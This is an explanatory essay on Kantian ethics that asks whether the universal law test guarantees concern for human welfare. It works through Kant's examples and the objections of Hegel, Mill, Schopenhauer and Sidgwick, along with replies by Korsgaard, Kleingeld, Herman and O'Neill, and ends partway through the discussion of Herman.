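# Does Kantian universalisability guarantee concern for human welfare?

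## What does Kant's universal law test ask of a principle?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a Prussian philosopher who held that morality rests on reason rather than on feeling or the results of actions. The central principle of his ethics, set out in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is roughly that a person may act only on a principle they can will as a law for everyone. Philosophers call a principle that meets this condition universalisable. They usually treat the condition as a test, in which you imagine everybody acting on your principle and ask whether you can will that while also willing to act on it yourself.

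It is not obvious whether an agent that obeys this rule must care about human welfare. The rule mentions neither happiness nor suffering, but Kant thought he could derive from it a duty to help people in need.

### Maxims and imperatives

Kant calls the principle an agent acts on a "maxim". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives maxims a standard form, "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. One example is "When I am short of money I will borrow on a promise I do not mean to keep, so as to get cash". Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, points out that Kant's own examples often leave out the end, as in the maxim of letting no insult go unavenged. The fuller form is more useful for the question about welfare, because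 two agents can do the same thing for different ends.

For Kant, moral rules are imperatives, or statements of what an agent that could act otherwise ought to do. Most imperatives are hypothetical, meaning that they apply only to someone who has a certain end. In Kant's example, a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are of equal worth as instructions, since each serves its aim perfectly. The instructions no longer apply to someone who gives up the aim. A categorical imperative, by contrast, applies to an agent simply as a rational being, whatever the agent wants.

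Kant tries to derive the content of morality from this idea alone. A hypothetical imperative has no definite content until an end is given, but a categorical imperative doesn't depend on an end or any other condition. A maxim can therefore conform only to the form of a law as such, which is to hold universally. Kant concludes that there is just one categorical imperative, the Formula of Universal Law, under which an agent should act only on a maxim by which it can "at the same time will that it become a universal law". In his examples he uses a variant, on which one should act as if one's maxim were to become a law of nature through one's own will. The derivation is quick, and Kant leaves the question of whether any such imperative binds us to the last part of the book. That question can stay open here, since what matters is what would follow for an agent that did obey.

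Kleingeld describes the test as one of possibility. The formula's words "can will" mean that nobody has to will that everyone act on the maxim, but one must be able to will this without contradiction. To will something is to commit oneself to bringing it about as far as one can, which is more than liking it or wishing for it. In an earlier article, *Contradiction and Kant’s Formula of Universal Law* (2017), Kleingeld complained that commentators routinely drop the words "at the same time" when they restate the formula. On her reading, these words carry its whole point, that the agent must be able to will the maxim as their own and as everyone's law simultaneously.

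### The false promise

In Kant's clearest example, a man needs money but knows he will never be able to repay it. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a fixed date, so he considers making the promise anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, breaks the universal law test into four steps.

First, the man states his maxim: when I think I am short of money, I will borrow and promise repayment, knowing that it will not come. Second, he recasts it as a law of nature, so that everyone who feels short of money always makes such promises. Third, he tries to conceive of himself acting on the maxim in that world, and he cannot. His plan requires a lender who believes him, but everyone there knows that people in need make false promises, so no lender would. He therefore never reaches the fourth step, which is to ask whether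 he could rationally will to act on his maxim in such a world.

Commentators disagree about where the contradiction lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates it in the imagined world, which would have to both contain and lack a practice of giving one's word. On Christine Korsgaard's influential reading, as Kleingeld reports it, the contradiction is practical, because in willing the law the borrower wills the defeat of the purpose in his maxim. Kleingeld herself places the contradiction between two acts of will. She compares the borrower to someone who wills to eat chocolate and also wills that nobody eat chocolate. (Willing that nobody *else* eat it would be greedy but consistent.) The borrower likewise wills that he get money by a false promise and wills a state of affairs in which no one, including him, can do so. Her version needs two assumptions, both of which she finds in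 Kant. The first is that everybody in the imagined world knows the law, and the second is that an agent who wills something also wills whatever the agent knows to follow necessarily and immediately from it. All three readings condemn the false promise, so this example gives no reason to choose among them.

The maxim of making a false promise is not contradictory in itself. False promises often work, which is why people make them. In her essay *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard stresses that a contradiction in the universalised maxim would not prove a contradiction in the maxim itself. She takes the formula to test whether the reasons in the maxim are sufficient for acting. This fits Kant's own account of the wrongdoer fairly well. Someone who breaks a duty wants the opposite principle to remain the law, but allows himself an exception, perhaps only this once.

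### Two ways of failing

Kant holds that a maxim can fail in two ways. It produces a contradiction in conception if a world in which everyone acts on it cannot be coherently conceived, or would defeat the maxim. It produces a contradiction in the will if such a world is conceivable, but willing that world conflicts with something else the agent must will. Kleingeld argues that these are two stages of a single test, just as a learner who cannot start the engine fails the driving test itself and not a separate engine-starting test.

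Kant gives four examples in the *Groundwork*. In the first, a man in despair proposes, out of self-love, to end his life whenever living longer is likely to bring more pain than pleasure. Kant replies that a nature that used the feeling meant to preserve life to destroy it would contradict itself. He also finds a contradiction in a universal law of making false promises. In the third example, a comfortable man neglects his talents for the sake of amusement. Kant grants that a world of such people could exist but denies that a rational being could will it. He says the same of a world in which everyone acts like the man in the fourth example, who is doing well but declines to help people in distress.

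Kant's example of neglected talents shows how much a contradiction in the will depends on what the agent "must also will". Kant says that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its capacities, since they serve all kinds of possible aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unconvincing. Nobody has the time or energy to develop every talent, and if reason did demand it, the idle man would be irrational even before anyone universalised his maxim. The entry therefore adds three premises: every person wills his or her own happiness; that happiness requires some developed talents, both one's own and other people's; and a rational agent wills the necessary and available means to its ends. Given these premises, no one can consistently will a world without talents. The repaired argument looks sound for ordinary people, but it depends mainly on premises about what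 the agent already wants, so it would have to be reworked for an agent that wanted something else.

Kant matches the two kinds of failure to two kinds of duty. A perfect duty forbids or requires a definite kind of act and allows no exception for the sake of inclination. An imperfect duty requires an end but leaves open how much to do for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the difference between "never" (or "always") and "sometimes and to some extent". A contradiction in conception yields a perfect duty not to act on the maxim, so one must never make the false promise. A contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty, so one must sometimes develop a talent and sometimes help others. Kant says in a footnote that he divides duties this way only to order his examples, and that he reserves the proper division for a later book.

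A maxim that passes the test is permitted, but nobody is required to act on it. In a note to the English edition of the *Groundwork*, the editor goes further and claims that universalisability can in general only disqualify particular maxims, and cannot produce a positive duty. The editor allows one exception, the duty of beneficence (acting to promote the happiness of others), because Kant holds that all rational beings pursue their own happiness. According to the editor, Kant bases the other fifteen ethical duties listed in his later *Metaphysics of Morals* on a different formula, that of treating humanity as an end. If the editor is right, the case for a link between the universal law test and human welfare depends on the derivation of beneficence alone.

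### The golden rule and forecasts of harm

The universal law test asks what an agent can will as law without contradiction, and the agent's likes do not settle the answer. Many readers take the test for a grander version of the golden rule, "do not do to others what you do not want done to you", but Kant thought that rule trivial and gave three reasons why it could not be a universal law. It gives no basis for duties to oneself. A convicted criminal could use it to argue against the judge, who would not like to go to prison either. And it cannot support a duty to help, because many people would gladly agree to go without help if that excused them from giving any. This last case is also a problem for Kant's own test, because it is not clear that a person who would give up all help in order to owe none contradicts himself in willing that everyone do the same.

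The test also does not depend on predicting consequences. Before applying it to the false promise, Kant considers whether lying would be prudent. It might not be, because the lie could be discovered and the lost trust could harm the liar more than the loan helped him. Kant sets this aside because someone who keeps his word out of worry about the results is following a rule of prudence, and breaking such a rule can sometimes be to his advantage. He writes that the maxim fails because it cannot fit into a possible universal legislation, not because of any harm to the agent or to others. He thinks one can see this without any experience of the world. Kleingeld likewise explains that the agent builds the imagined world from the content of the maxim and its immediate implications, without estimating what would probably happen over time.

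The test rejects the false promise because, if everyone made such promises, saying "I will repay" would no longer be a way to get money. The misery of life without credit does not count against it. The distinction between what a universalised principle implies and what we predict would happen is not perfectly sharp, though, since the claim that lenders would catch on relies on a fact about lenders, if a very safe one. O'Neill's version of the test openly gives the agent basic knowledge of its own vulnerability and of the normal effects of its acts.

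### What would count as a guarantee

Here, universalisability guarantees concern for human welfare if every agent that acts only on maxims that pass the test will show that concern, whatever its final ends (the things it pursues for their own sake). A single coherent counterexample therefore refutes the claim, however rare or strange the agent. Obedience to the test is assumed here, and why an agent would obey it is a separate question.

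This is a high standard, but Kant more or less sets it himself. In the *Groundwork* he insists that duty must hold for all rational beings, and that it is a law for human beings only for that reason. What follows merely from the natural predisposition of humanity, or from certain feelings and propensities, can give someone a maxim but not a law. An argument that produced concern only in agents who happened to be sociable or tender-hearted would therefore fail Kant's own standard. He does allow himself one general premise about motives, that every dependent rational being aims at its own happiness, and it is fair to ask how much that premise can establish. A result that held only for creatures with human needs would be valuable, but it would not be a guarantee.

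"Concern" also needs defining, because it comes in degrees. The weakest form is not harming people. Kant describes a merchant who never overcharges, so that a child can buy from him at the same price as anyone else. The merchant has no particular affection for his customers and charges fair prices because they are good for business. Helping people in need is more demanding, but it can also be self-interested. A ship's captain might answer every distress call because he wants other ships to answer his, and so save lives for the sake of his own safety. The strongest form is to have other people's welfare as a final end, as Kant's friend of humanity does when he delights in the contentment of others with no thought of vanity or advantage. This form does not require warm feeling. Kant imagines the same man so numbed by grief that the distress of others no longer touches him, yet still helping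 them from duty. Kant says that this practical kind of love lies in the will.

An agent can meet one of these grades without meeting another. Someone who wants people in general to flourish may be willing to harm one of them for the sake of five. An agent can also refrain from harm without caring about anyone's welfare, because a prohibition restricts the means an agent may use but not its ends. Suppose a recluse wants only to prove theorems. He does not lie to his neighbours or steal their firewood, but he regards these prohibitions much as a chess player regards the rule that bishops move diagonally, as a limit on how he may pursue his aim. If the village below him floods and he does nothing, he has harmed nobody and lost nothing he wanted. If Kant's argument for helping succeeds, the recluse must sometimes take a boat down to help, but he could do that and still care only about the theorems.

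## Does the test forbid anything before values are put into it?

The oldest objection to the universal law test is that it forbids nothing by itself. On this view, the test yields a prohibition only after somebody has decided that promises, property or human life are good, and the prohibition comes entirely from that decision. If the objection is right, the test cannot guarantee even the weakest grade of concern for welfare, which is not harming people, because an agent that did not value people could harm them freely without contradicting itself. The objection is most serious for the contradiction in conception, because Kant bases the perfect duties on it.

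### The charge of emptiness

Hermann Andreas Pistorius, a German pastor, made the objection in a 1786 review of the *Groundwork*, a year after its publication. According to *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021), a chapter on his review, he argued that the categorical imperative needs a prior conception of the good, because we cannot tell which laws we could will for everyone until we know what is worth willing. Kant replied explicitly in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he insisted even more firmly that the right comes before the good. The chapter finds a better reply in Kant's other claims that humanity is an end in itself and that morality as a whole aims at a "highest good". Neither claim is part of the universal law test, so this defence concedes at least part of Pistorius's objection. Kleingeld notes that another critic, G. A. Tittel, published a similar complaint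 in the same year.

G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) gave the objection its best-known form, first in an 1802 essay on natural law and then in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821). Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, finds three claims in the later passage: nobody can derive a set of duties from the bare idea of doing one's duty for its own sake; if someone brings in candidate duties from outside, consistency does not sort the real ones from the false; and immoral acts can pass the test. Hegel argues that there is no contradiction in a world without property, in the non-existence of a particular people or family, or in "the complete absence of human life", so a test of bare consistency could not rule them out. Theft and murder produce a contradiction only for someone who already holds that property and life should exist and deserve respect.

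John Stuart Mill made a related complaint in *Utilitarianism* (1861), that Kant "fails, almost grotesquely" to show any contradiction in all rational beings adopting outrageously immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose to live with the results. Mill concluded that Kant was really appealing to utility. On Mill's reading, the test would protect human welfare rather well, since each prohibition would rest on the harm that universal wrongdoing causes.

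Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, explains why Kant cannot define a rational being as one that opposes bad consequences. Such a being would contradict itself by willing a harmful law, but Kant is trying to show that a rational will is a moral will, so his argument would be circular if he built morality into the definition of rationality. The contradiction must therefore arise for an agent whose rationality has no moral content yet. A guarantee of concern for human welfare is also worth having only if it covers such agents, since it is trivial that agents who already oppose human suffering will oppose it.

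### Deposits and the poor

Hegel's main example comes from the *Critique of Practical Reason*. A man is holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. His maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means, which would include keeping the deposit. Kant argues that if a law allowed everyone to deny a deposit that nobody can prove, there would be no deposits. Hegel replies that this proves nothing, because a world without deposits is consistent in itself and conflicts only with a world that has them. He objects that Kant has assumed there ought to be property without answering the interesting question of why.

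Korsgaard answers that the contradiction lies in the agent, who uses deposits to get rich while willing a world without them, and that Hegel has looked for it in the wrong place. The argument doesn't need to assume that deposits are good, because the man is relying on them. Freyenhagen sets out the same reply on the Kantians' behalf, that by using the institution the agent already accepts it as far as the argument requires, whatever its merits. One small difficulty is that the man already has the money and could say he doesn't care whether anyone makes a deposit again. The Kantian therefore has to treat the universal law as one that has always held and that everybody knows, in which case nobody would have left the money with him.

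This seems a good answer to Hegel's objection as he states it, but it leaves open whether a society should have deposits. The test only forbids people who use the practice from exploiting it, and someone with no use for deposits has no commitment to them that they could contradict.

The other Hegelian case makes the test look too strict. Korsgaard quotes the version by F. H. Bradley, an English philosopher influenced by Hegel. The rule "help the poor" presupposes that there are poor people, but if everyone followed it, there would be none left. The rule would therefore remove the condition it depends on, as theft does, so the test would have to forbid charity as well as stealing.

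One reply is that Bradley has misstated the maxim, which is to help those who need help. A person can hold that policy in a world where nobody needs help, much as a lifeguard can be on duty when nobody is swimming. Korsgaard prefers a reply that appeals to the giver's purpose. The giver wants to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty satisfies that purpose better than any donation could. This is surely right about the ordinary giver, but it makes the verdict depend on what the giver wants, which matters a good deal when people's purposes are less kind.

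### Three readings of the contradiction

Korsgaard distinguishes three accounts of what goes wrong when an immoral maxim becomes a universal law. On the logical account, the proposed action becomes inconceivable. On the teleological account, the maxim could not be a law in a system of nature whose parts all serve purposes. On the practical account, the action would no longer achieve the agent's purpose. The maxim of making a false promise fails on all three, so separating them requires a harder case.

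Paul Dietrichson, a defender of the logical reading, imagined a woman who decides to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth. Korsgaard thinks this is not yet a proper maxim because it includes no reason for the killing. She substitutes the maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep.

The logical reading works for the false promise because promising is a practice, which exists only while people generally follow its rules, and universal false promising would end it. Killing, by contrast, is what Korsgaard calls a natural action. It depends only on the laws of nature, so no amount of killing will make it impossible. A world in which every tired parent kills a crying child is horrible but easy to conceive, and Korsgaard remarks that this could happen in our own world.

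Dietrichson's solution was that we can conceive such a world but cannot will it, so the maxim fails through a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard objects that this produces the wrong kind of duty. In the *Groundwork* a contradiction in the will yields only an imperfect duty, which allows latitude that the duty not to kill one's children does not. Kant's later writings allow some perfect duties that rest on ends we must not act against. But the law cannot make anyone hold an end, so nobody can enforce those duties, whereas the state may enforce the duty not to murder.

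Kleingeld (2019), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, ranks this difficulty among the most important facing the formula, and accepts that the maxim of killing for convenience produces only a contradiction in the will. She reports that the difficulty has led Kantians to play down the universal law test, or to supplement it with other principles, when they write about murder. This is a serious gap for the question about welfare, because a contradiction in the will depends on what else the agent must will, and the prohibition on killing would then depend on that too.

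The teleological reading seems at first to avoid this problem, since it can assign purposes to instincts and natural actions as well as to practices. Kant's argument about suicide, for example, relies on the natural purpose of self-love. Similarly, one could say that the purpose of promising is to create trust, and that universal false promising would make it unfit for that purpose. For the sleepless mother, the argument would presumably be that parental feeling exists to keep children alive, and that a universal law of killing them would defeat that purpose.

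But the mother may have no reason to care. Korsgaard raises this problem about the suicide, who does not want his instinct for self-preservation to work well and may not mind whether anyone else's does. He can say that both the instinct and its purpose should go. H. J. Paton, the teleological reading's main proponent, tried to avoid the problem by holding that a rational agent is committed to a systematic harmony of human purposes rather than to the purposes of nature. Even so, he had to assume that keeping promises is essential to that harmony, which brings back Hegel's question about why the system needs such a practice at all. The teleological reading could protect human life if preserving life were among its starting purposes, but its defenders would first have to add that purpose and show that every rational agent shares it.

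Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, disputes Korsgaard's ranking of the readings. He argues that she misunderstands the role of teleology in Kant's thinking, and that the logical reading is truer to Kant's text than the practical one. He may be right about the text, but being faithful to it does not by itself supply an objection to the sleepless mother.

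### What the practical reading can do about killing

On the practical reading, the test forbids actions that achieve their purpose only because they are exceptional. You imagine that your method is the standard way of getting what you want, and ask whether it would still work. Korsgaard's main argument for this reading comes from Kant's account of ordinary means and ends. To will an end is to regard oneself as the cause that will bring it about, and a cause works through means. A rational agent who wills the end therefore wills the necessary means within its power. The borrower relies on the rule "if you want ready cash, make a false promise", but also wills a world in which that rule is false. Any agent capable of pursuing goals would face this conflict, whatever its moral assumptions, so Korsgaard avoids the circularity that threatened Mill's reading.

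She applies the reading to killing with an example she calls silly. You are second in line for a job and consider murdering the successful candidate. If your purpose is only that he should be dead, universal killing will not defeat it, because killing would still work. But a world where people kill to get jobs threatens the purpose of having the job, because you become the next victim.

One objection is that the universal law seems to thwart your wish to stay alive, which was not the purpose in your maxim. If the test could draw on any wish an agent happened to have, it would require information about people's other desires and give different answers to different people. Korsgaard replies that staying alive is a condition of having the job, and so is already part of the purpose. She supports this with Mill's point that without security nothing we possess would be worth anything to us beyond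 the moment. She holds that to want something is to want to be secure in possessing it, and that nobody could be secure in a world where violence was the usual way of getting things.

Her second argument is about the social conditions that violence relies on. Murdering a rival gets you a job only because employers choose people in some other way, which ranked you second. If murder became the standard method, employers would change their procedure, perhaps by keeping the candidates' names secret. Cheating in an entrance examination is similar, since schools would drop an examination in which everybody cheated.

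These arguments are fairly persuasive for robbery, usurpation and other violence for lasting gain, provided the agent could be attacked in turn. They do not obviously apply to the sleepless mother. She wants to sleep, and she could still do so in a world where other parents kill their crying children. Nor would that world threaten her, because she is an adult. One could reply that under such a law she might not have survived her own infancy, but this reply applies only to mothers who cried enough as infants to have been at risk.

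Korsgaard admits that the universal law test fails to rule out some killings. Somebody who kills out of hatred or revenge wants only the immediate result, so the appeal to security does not apply. The test also permits suicide to escape misery, because universal suicide would not prevent the release that the person seeks. She thinks that the Formula of Humanity, Kant's principle that we must always treat humanity as an end, handles these killings easily. She defends the universal law test by saying that Kant designed it for the temptation to make oneself an exception, which is the form in which most people meet evil. That is a reasonable defence of the test as a guide for ordinary people. But a guarantee must also cover unusual agents, and the test does not forbid murder from hatred or revenge, which is quite familiar.

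### How the verdict follows the purpose

The reading that handles killing best therefore relies most on the agent's own purpose. *About the Groundwork*, an online commentary on Kant's book, states that in a contradiction in conception, the end that the agent thwarts is contingent, such as getting money for a present emergency. The test could therefore give a different result for an agent who did the same thing for a different end.

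Suppose a saboteur makes false promises because he wants people to stop trusting promises. If everyone did the same, trust would collapse and his purpose would be achieved. Korsgaard answered Bradley that a universal law raises no contradiction if it achieves the agent's purpose by another route, and that answer applies to the saboteur as well as to the charitable giver. The table applies the same reasoning to three acts, each with two possible purposes, on Bradley's assumption that universal giving would end poverty.

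| Act | Purpose in the maxim | What happens to the purpose if everyone does it | Result on the practical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | To get a loan | Defeated, because lenders believe nobody | Fails |
| False promise | To destroy trust in promises | Achieved | Passes |
| Giving to the poor | To relieve poverty | Achieved | Passes |
| Giving to the poor | To go on receiving the gratitude of the poor | Defeated, because no poor people remain | Fails |
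| Killing a rival | To hold his job securely | Defeated, because the killer is the next victim | Fails |
| Killing a rival | To take revenge | Achieved | Passes |

The people affected fare the same whatever the agent's purpose. A lender loses as much to the saboteur as to the borrower, and a poor family can eat as well on a vain man's money as on a kind man's. The test's result depends on how the agent's method relates to the agent's goal, and the victim's welfare matters to the test only if it happens to affect that relation.

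Kleingeld's account might seem to avoid this problem, since it locates the conflict between willing a maxim as one's own and willing it as a universal law. She objects that rival readings don't fit Kant's claim that a bad maxim contradicts itself. Korsgaard, at least for contradictions in the will, has to add something else for the maxim to contradict, such as a purpose essential to every will. Kleingeld finds early evidence for her own account in notes that Kant probably made in 1764–65, where he describes theft as willing something from a private perspective and rejecting it from a public one. She connects this with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's contrast between a person's particular will and the general will.

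Kleingeld's account offers an answer to Hegel, who held that a contradiction must always be with some content that we already presuppose. For her, that content is the agent's own maxim, so nobody has to add the value of property. Her account also seems at first to rule out the maxim of the saboteur, who wills to make false promises and wills a world in which nobody can. But he can borrow the other reply to Bradley and say that his policy is to make false promises wherever people still trust them, and that in a world without trust he would have nothing to do, like the charitable person in a world without poverty. Whether he may state his maxim this way is a further dispute about how maxims should be worded.

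Killing for convenience remains a problem on Kleingeld's account too. The mother can still kill in a world where everyone like her kills, so she is not willing both that she act on her maxim and that nobody be able to. Kleingeld does recognise a second kind of conflict, equivalent to a contradiction in the will, in which people could act on a universal maxim but its content still prevents an agent from willing it both as a personal policy and as a law. To find one here, a Kantian would have to show that the mother's plan for sleeping conflicts with her willing that other parents do the same, and it is hard to see why they would conflict if no one threatens her or anything she wants.

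### Protecting bad practices

Freyenhagen reviews the recent Kantian replies to Hegel and judges them less successful than their defenders do. He accepts that the reply about deposits need not justify the institution, but thinks that judging a maxim separately from the institution it exploits creates blind spots, because not all free-riding or non-compliance is wrong.

Freyenhagen's example is Rosa Parks, who defied segregation on American buses in the 1950s. If her maxim was always to sit at the front, the test seems to condemn her, because there are too few front seats for everyone to act on it. Kantians would restate her maxim as opposing unjust institutions by permissible means. He replies that this is too abstract to guide her, because she needs to know whether sitting at the front is a permissible means.

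The example is a little unfair to the Kantians. The same argument would forbid anyone always to take a window seat, and Kantians can naturally reply that such people intend to sit there when a seat is free. But a better example supports the same general point. Suppose an abolitionist promises to pay a slave trader for a captive, intending to free the captive and never to pay. If everyone who wanted to free captives did this, traders would stop giving credit to strangers and the captive would remain captive. The practical reading condemns this false promise for the same reason it condemns the borrower's. Korsgaard herself says that Kant's theory is least plausible when other people have already introduced evil into the situation, and she cites his notorious view that one may not lie even to a murderer looking for his victim.

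Some Kantians answer such cases by asking more of the agent. Barbara Herman, a leading defender of Kantian ethics, holds that people can use the test properly only after learning "rules of moral salience" for recognising which features of a situation call for moral thought. Freyenhagen suspects that the test then adds little, since someone who already sees that another person is in danger and is disposed to act well may not need to universalise anything. He also points out that people learn such rules from their society, so in a corrupt society the test would no longer provide an independent check. Defenders can still say that the test helps people weigh the relevant features against each other and expose self-serving excuses. Freyenhagen allows that it may not be wholly redundant, but he judges that the Hegelians narrowly win the argument. Few Kantians now seem to expect the formula alone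 to sort right from wrong acts. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an "overwhelming consensus" that it does not provide such a procedure.

The charge of emptiness still goes too far if it means that the test forbids nothing. The borrower and the man with the deposit cannot will their maxims as laws, and we can show this without assuming that credit or property is valuable. The contradiction in conception test rules out exploiting promises, deposits and examinations for ordinary gain. If Korsgaard's argument about security is sound, it also rules out much violence by people who could suffer the same violence themselves. These prohibitions benefit human beings, who depend heavily on being able to trust one another.

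Before values are put into it, the test forbids much less than a general duty not to harm people would. It permits the avenger's maxim, and probably that of the parent who kills for a night's sleep, but forbids the abolitionist's. Even when the verdict is welcome, the reason for it may be wrong. Freyenhagen adds in a note that it is implausible to say torture is wrong chiefly because we cannot universalise a maxim of torturing, when the obvious reason is what it does to the victim. Kant rests the duty to help people in need on the contradiction in the will, and does not claim that the contradiction in conception requires it.

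## Does Kant's argument against indifference succeed?

The man in Kant's fourth example is doing well and sees other people struggling with hardships he could relieve, but he asks what their troubles have to do with him. He isn't cruel or dishonest, and he won't take anything from them or even envy them, but he doesn't want to contribute to their welfare or help them in distress. This short passage is the only place in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* where Kant tries to derive a duty to help from the universal law test.

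Kant concedes that the human race could survive if everybody thought like this man. He even says it would do better than when people chatter about sympathy and sometimes practise it, but also cheat and violate one another's rights. The maxim therefore produces no contradiction in conception. But Kant denies that anyone could will such a world. The man might one day find that he "needs the love and sympathetic participation of others", and by his own law he would have robbed himself of all hope of receiving them.

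The argument has five steps:

1. A world in which everyone is indifferent to other people's needs is conceivable.
2. The agent may come to need help that only other people can give.
3. A rational agent wills the help it needs.
4. An agent that wills universal indifference wills that nobody help it.
5. An agent that willed universal indifference would therefore will both that it receive help and that it receive none.

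If the steps hold, the man cannot will his maxim as a law for everyone, so he may not act on it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise needs qualifying, because human infants die without help. If everyone had always been indifferent to every kind of need, there would be no human race. Kant must be assuming that parents in the imagined world still feed their children, whether from instinct or because they owe it to them, and that people are indifferent only to people other than their own children. This limited indifference is also more common than indifference to everyone.

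The second premise is only that the agent may need help. A rich and healthy man might get through life without needing a stranger's charity, and Kant writes only that cases of need could sometimes arise. That is enough if the third premise is about a conditional policy, on which the agent wills now that he be helped if he ever needs it. A mother who has decided that somebody should look after her children if she dies young cannot consistently also sign a paper ensuring that nobody will. Her two decisions conflict when she makes them, whether or not she dies young.

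The third premise is the hard one. Kant supports it with the principle, which Korsgaard also uses, that a rational agent who wills an end wills the necessary means within its power. If a man wants to live and a flood has trapped him on his roof, a neighbour's boat may be his only means of survival. On the roof, he doesn't control the boat, so the principle doesn't commit him to willing that the neighbour bring it. But in the test he decides by his own will how everyone acts, so the neighbour's help is within his power. This explains why Kant says that the man robs himself.

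Kant's wording raises a further difficulty. He speaks of the assistance that the man "wishes for himself", but wishing for something is weaker than willing it. The argument works only if the man must will, all things considered, to receive help, and according to most of the objections, he need not.

The fourth premise is fairly safe as long as universal indifference is a law of nature, because such a law has no exceptions, so nobody in that world helps the man out of kindness.

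### The charge of egoism

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), a German philosopher who admired Kant's theory of knowledge but attacked his ethics, complains in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) that Kant's formula does not yet give us a moral law. Under the formula, I must act on what I can will as a law for everyone, but I still have to find out what that is. Schopenhauer thinks the fourth example shows that my own interest decides this throughout Kant's ethics. A universal law governs how other people treat me as well as how I treat them, and I do not want them to abandon me when I am in trouble. So I agree to help them in return for their help. On this reading, the duty to help is an egoist's bargain, and the categorical imperative is really a hypothetical one: help others if you may need help yourself.

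Schopenhauer adds that some people have no reason to accept the bargain. If a man is confident enough in his strength to expect that he will always be the one acting and never the one suffering, he can will both indifference and injustice as universal laws.

Schopenhauer agrees with Kant that morality is separate from self-interest, as a book chapter titled *Schopenhauer* explains. But he objects that the idea of a universal law cannot separate them, because reason contributes only a demand for consistency to morality, and that demand is compatible with any content. For him, concern for other people's welfare comes from compassion.

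Kantians reply that he has mistaken the role of self-interest in the argument. The best-known version of this reply is Barbara Herman's *Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons* (1984). According to *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012), a commentary posted on a blog about Kant, she grants that it is no "crude misunderstanding" to find a prudential argument in the passage, but objects that such an argument would contradict the main purpose of the *Groundwork*, which is to separate morality from prudence. She treats the indifferent man's attitude as a special case of a general fault, preferring oneself and claiming exemption from a rule one accepts for others.

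A purely self-interested adviser would tell the man to carry on refusing to help others, or perhaps to help just often enough to keep up appearances. His refusal does not make anyone else refuse, so if he is discreet, he can ignore everyone in distress and still expect strangers to rescue him. Kant condemns the maxim anyway, although the man will never suffer the loss of help that would follow if everyone adopted it. The prospect of losing help therefore cannot be the reason for the duty. Kant uses the man's interest in being helped to show that it conflicts with willing the maxim as a universal law, and he can do this without endorsing that interest.

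This reply answers the accusation that Kant recommends a bargain, but not Schopenhauer's point about the strong man. The barrister can't expose an inconsistency if the witness never made the earlier statement. Likewise, Kant can't expose one in an agent who has no interest in help, even if self-interest was never the ground of the duty.

### People who would rather go without

Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, imagined two people who have no such interest, or not enough of it. Sidgwick was a utilitarian and did not want to defend indifference. He thought reason requires each of us to aim at other people's happiness, and that Kant had reached much the same conclusion. But he did not find Kant's arguments cogent, and based his own conclusion on a principle he considered self-evident, that anyone else's good is as rational an aim as one's own.

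The first person Sidgwick describes is so independent, and so dislikes being obliged to anyone, that he would endure any hardship rather than accept help. Sidgwick argues that "everyone in need wishes for help" is an empirical claim, which Kant cannot know without experience. The second person is a strong man who would want help in an actual emergency. But after weighing what is likely to happen in life, he thinks that he and people like him would gain more if everyone acted egoistically, since benevolence is likely to bring them "more trouble than profit".

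The independent man denies the third premise and would refuse the boat that came to rescue him from his roof. The strong man would get in, but he is choosing a policy for his whole life, and he prefers a world without rescues to one in which he has to perform them. Similarly, a householder who declines fire insurance will want the money if his house burns down, but he does not contradict himself by deciding that the premiums cost too much. A gambler can accept the risk even when the odds are against him. Kant himself admits, in his objection to the golden rule, that some people would give up others' help to be excused from helping them.

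One might reply that nobody can make the strong man's calculation, but this would show only that his choice is incautious, not that it is contradictory. Kant argues elsewhere in the *Groundwork* that we cannot say with certainty what would make us happy. For example, wealth may bring envy, and a long life may be a long misery. Someone who doesn't know what he will want in twenty years also doesn't know what help he is giving up. This is a good reason for caution, but Kant refuses to base a duty on that kind of prudence.

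Herman treats the gambler as a further reason to reject the prudential reading. If the argument were about risk, people who avoid risk would owe more help than people who accept it. Her own defence therefore needs a premise that holds however much risk someone will tolerate.

### Ends that nobody can give up

Onora O'Neill defends the argument by applying the principle about means to human ends in general. Human beings are not self-sufficient, so their projects will sometimes require other people's help. Someone who wills that nobody ever help anybody therefore rejects means that his own ends may require. This is true even if he dislikes being helped, because his commitment to those means comes from having ends, not from wanting help.

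This is a good answer to people who find help humiliating but still want what it would get them. It is less effective against someone who holds his ends provisionally. A climber may want to reach the summit only if he can do it unaided, and abandon the attempt if he can't. Since his end is an unaided ascent, he can will every means it requires without willing rescue.

Herman tries to close this gap. She says that we pursue our ends by three kinds of means: our own powers, things, and the services of other people. She also claims that agents have ends that matter more to them than anything they could gain from a policy of never helping, and that there are ends they cannot give up, which she connects with Kant's notion of "true needs". Because our powers are limited, no finite agent can be sure that it will never need help with these ends.

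The second claim matters most because it undermines the comparison with insurance. A householder can accept the loss of his house and pursue something else, but he cannot in the same way accept the loss of what he needs to pursue anything. If agents have ends they cannot abandon, they also cannot consistently abandon the only means to those ends, whatever the odds. The gambler who says he accepts the risk has not really accepted it, because that would mean giving up an end he still has.

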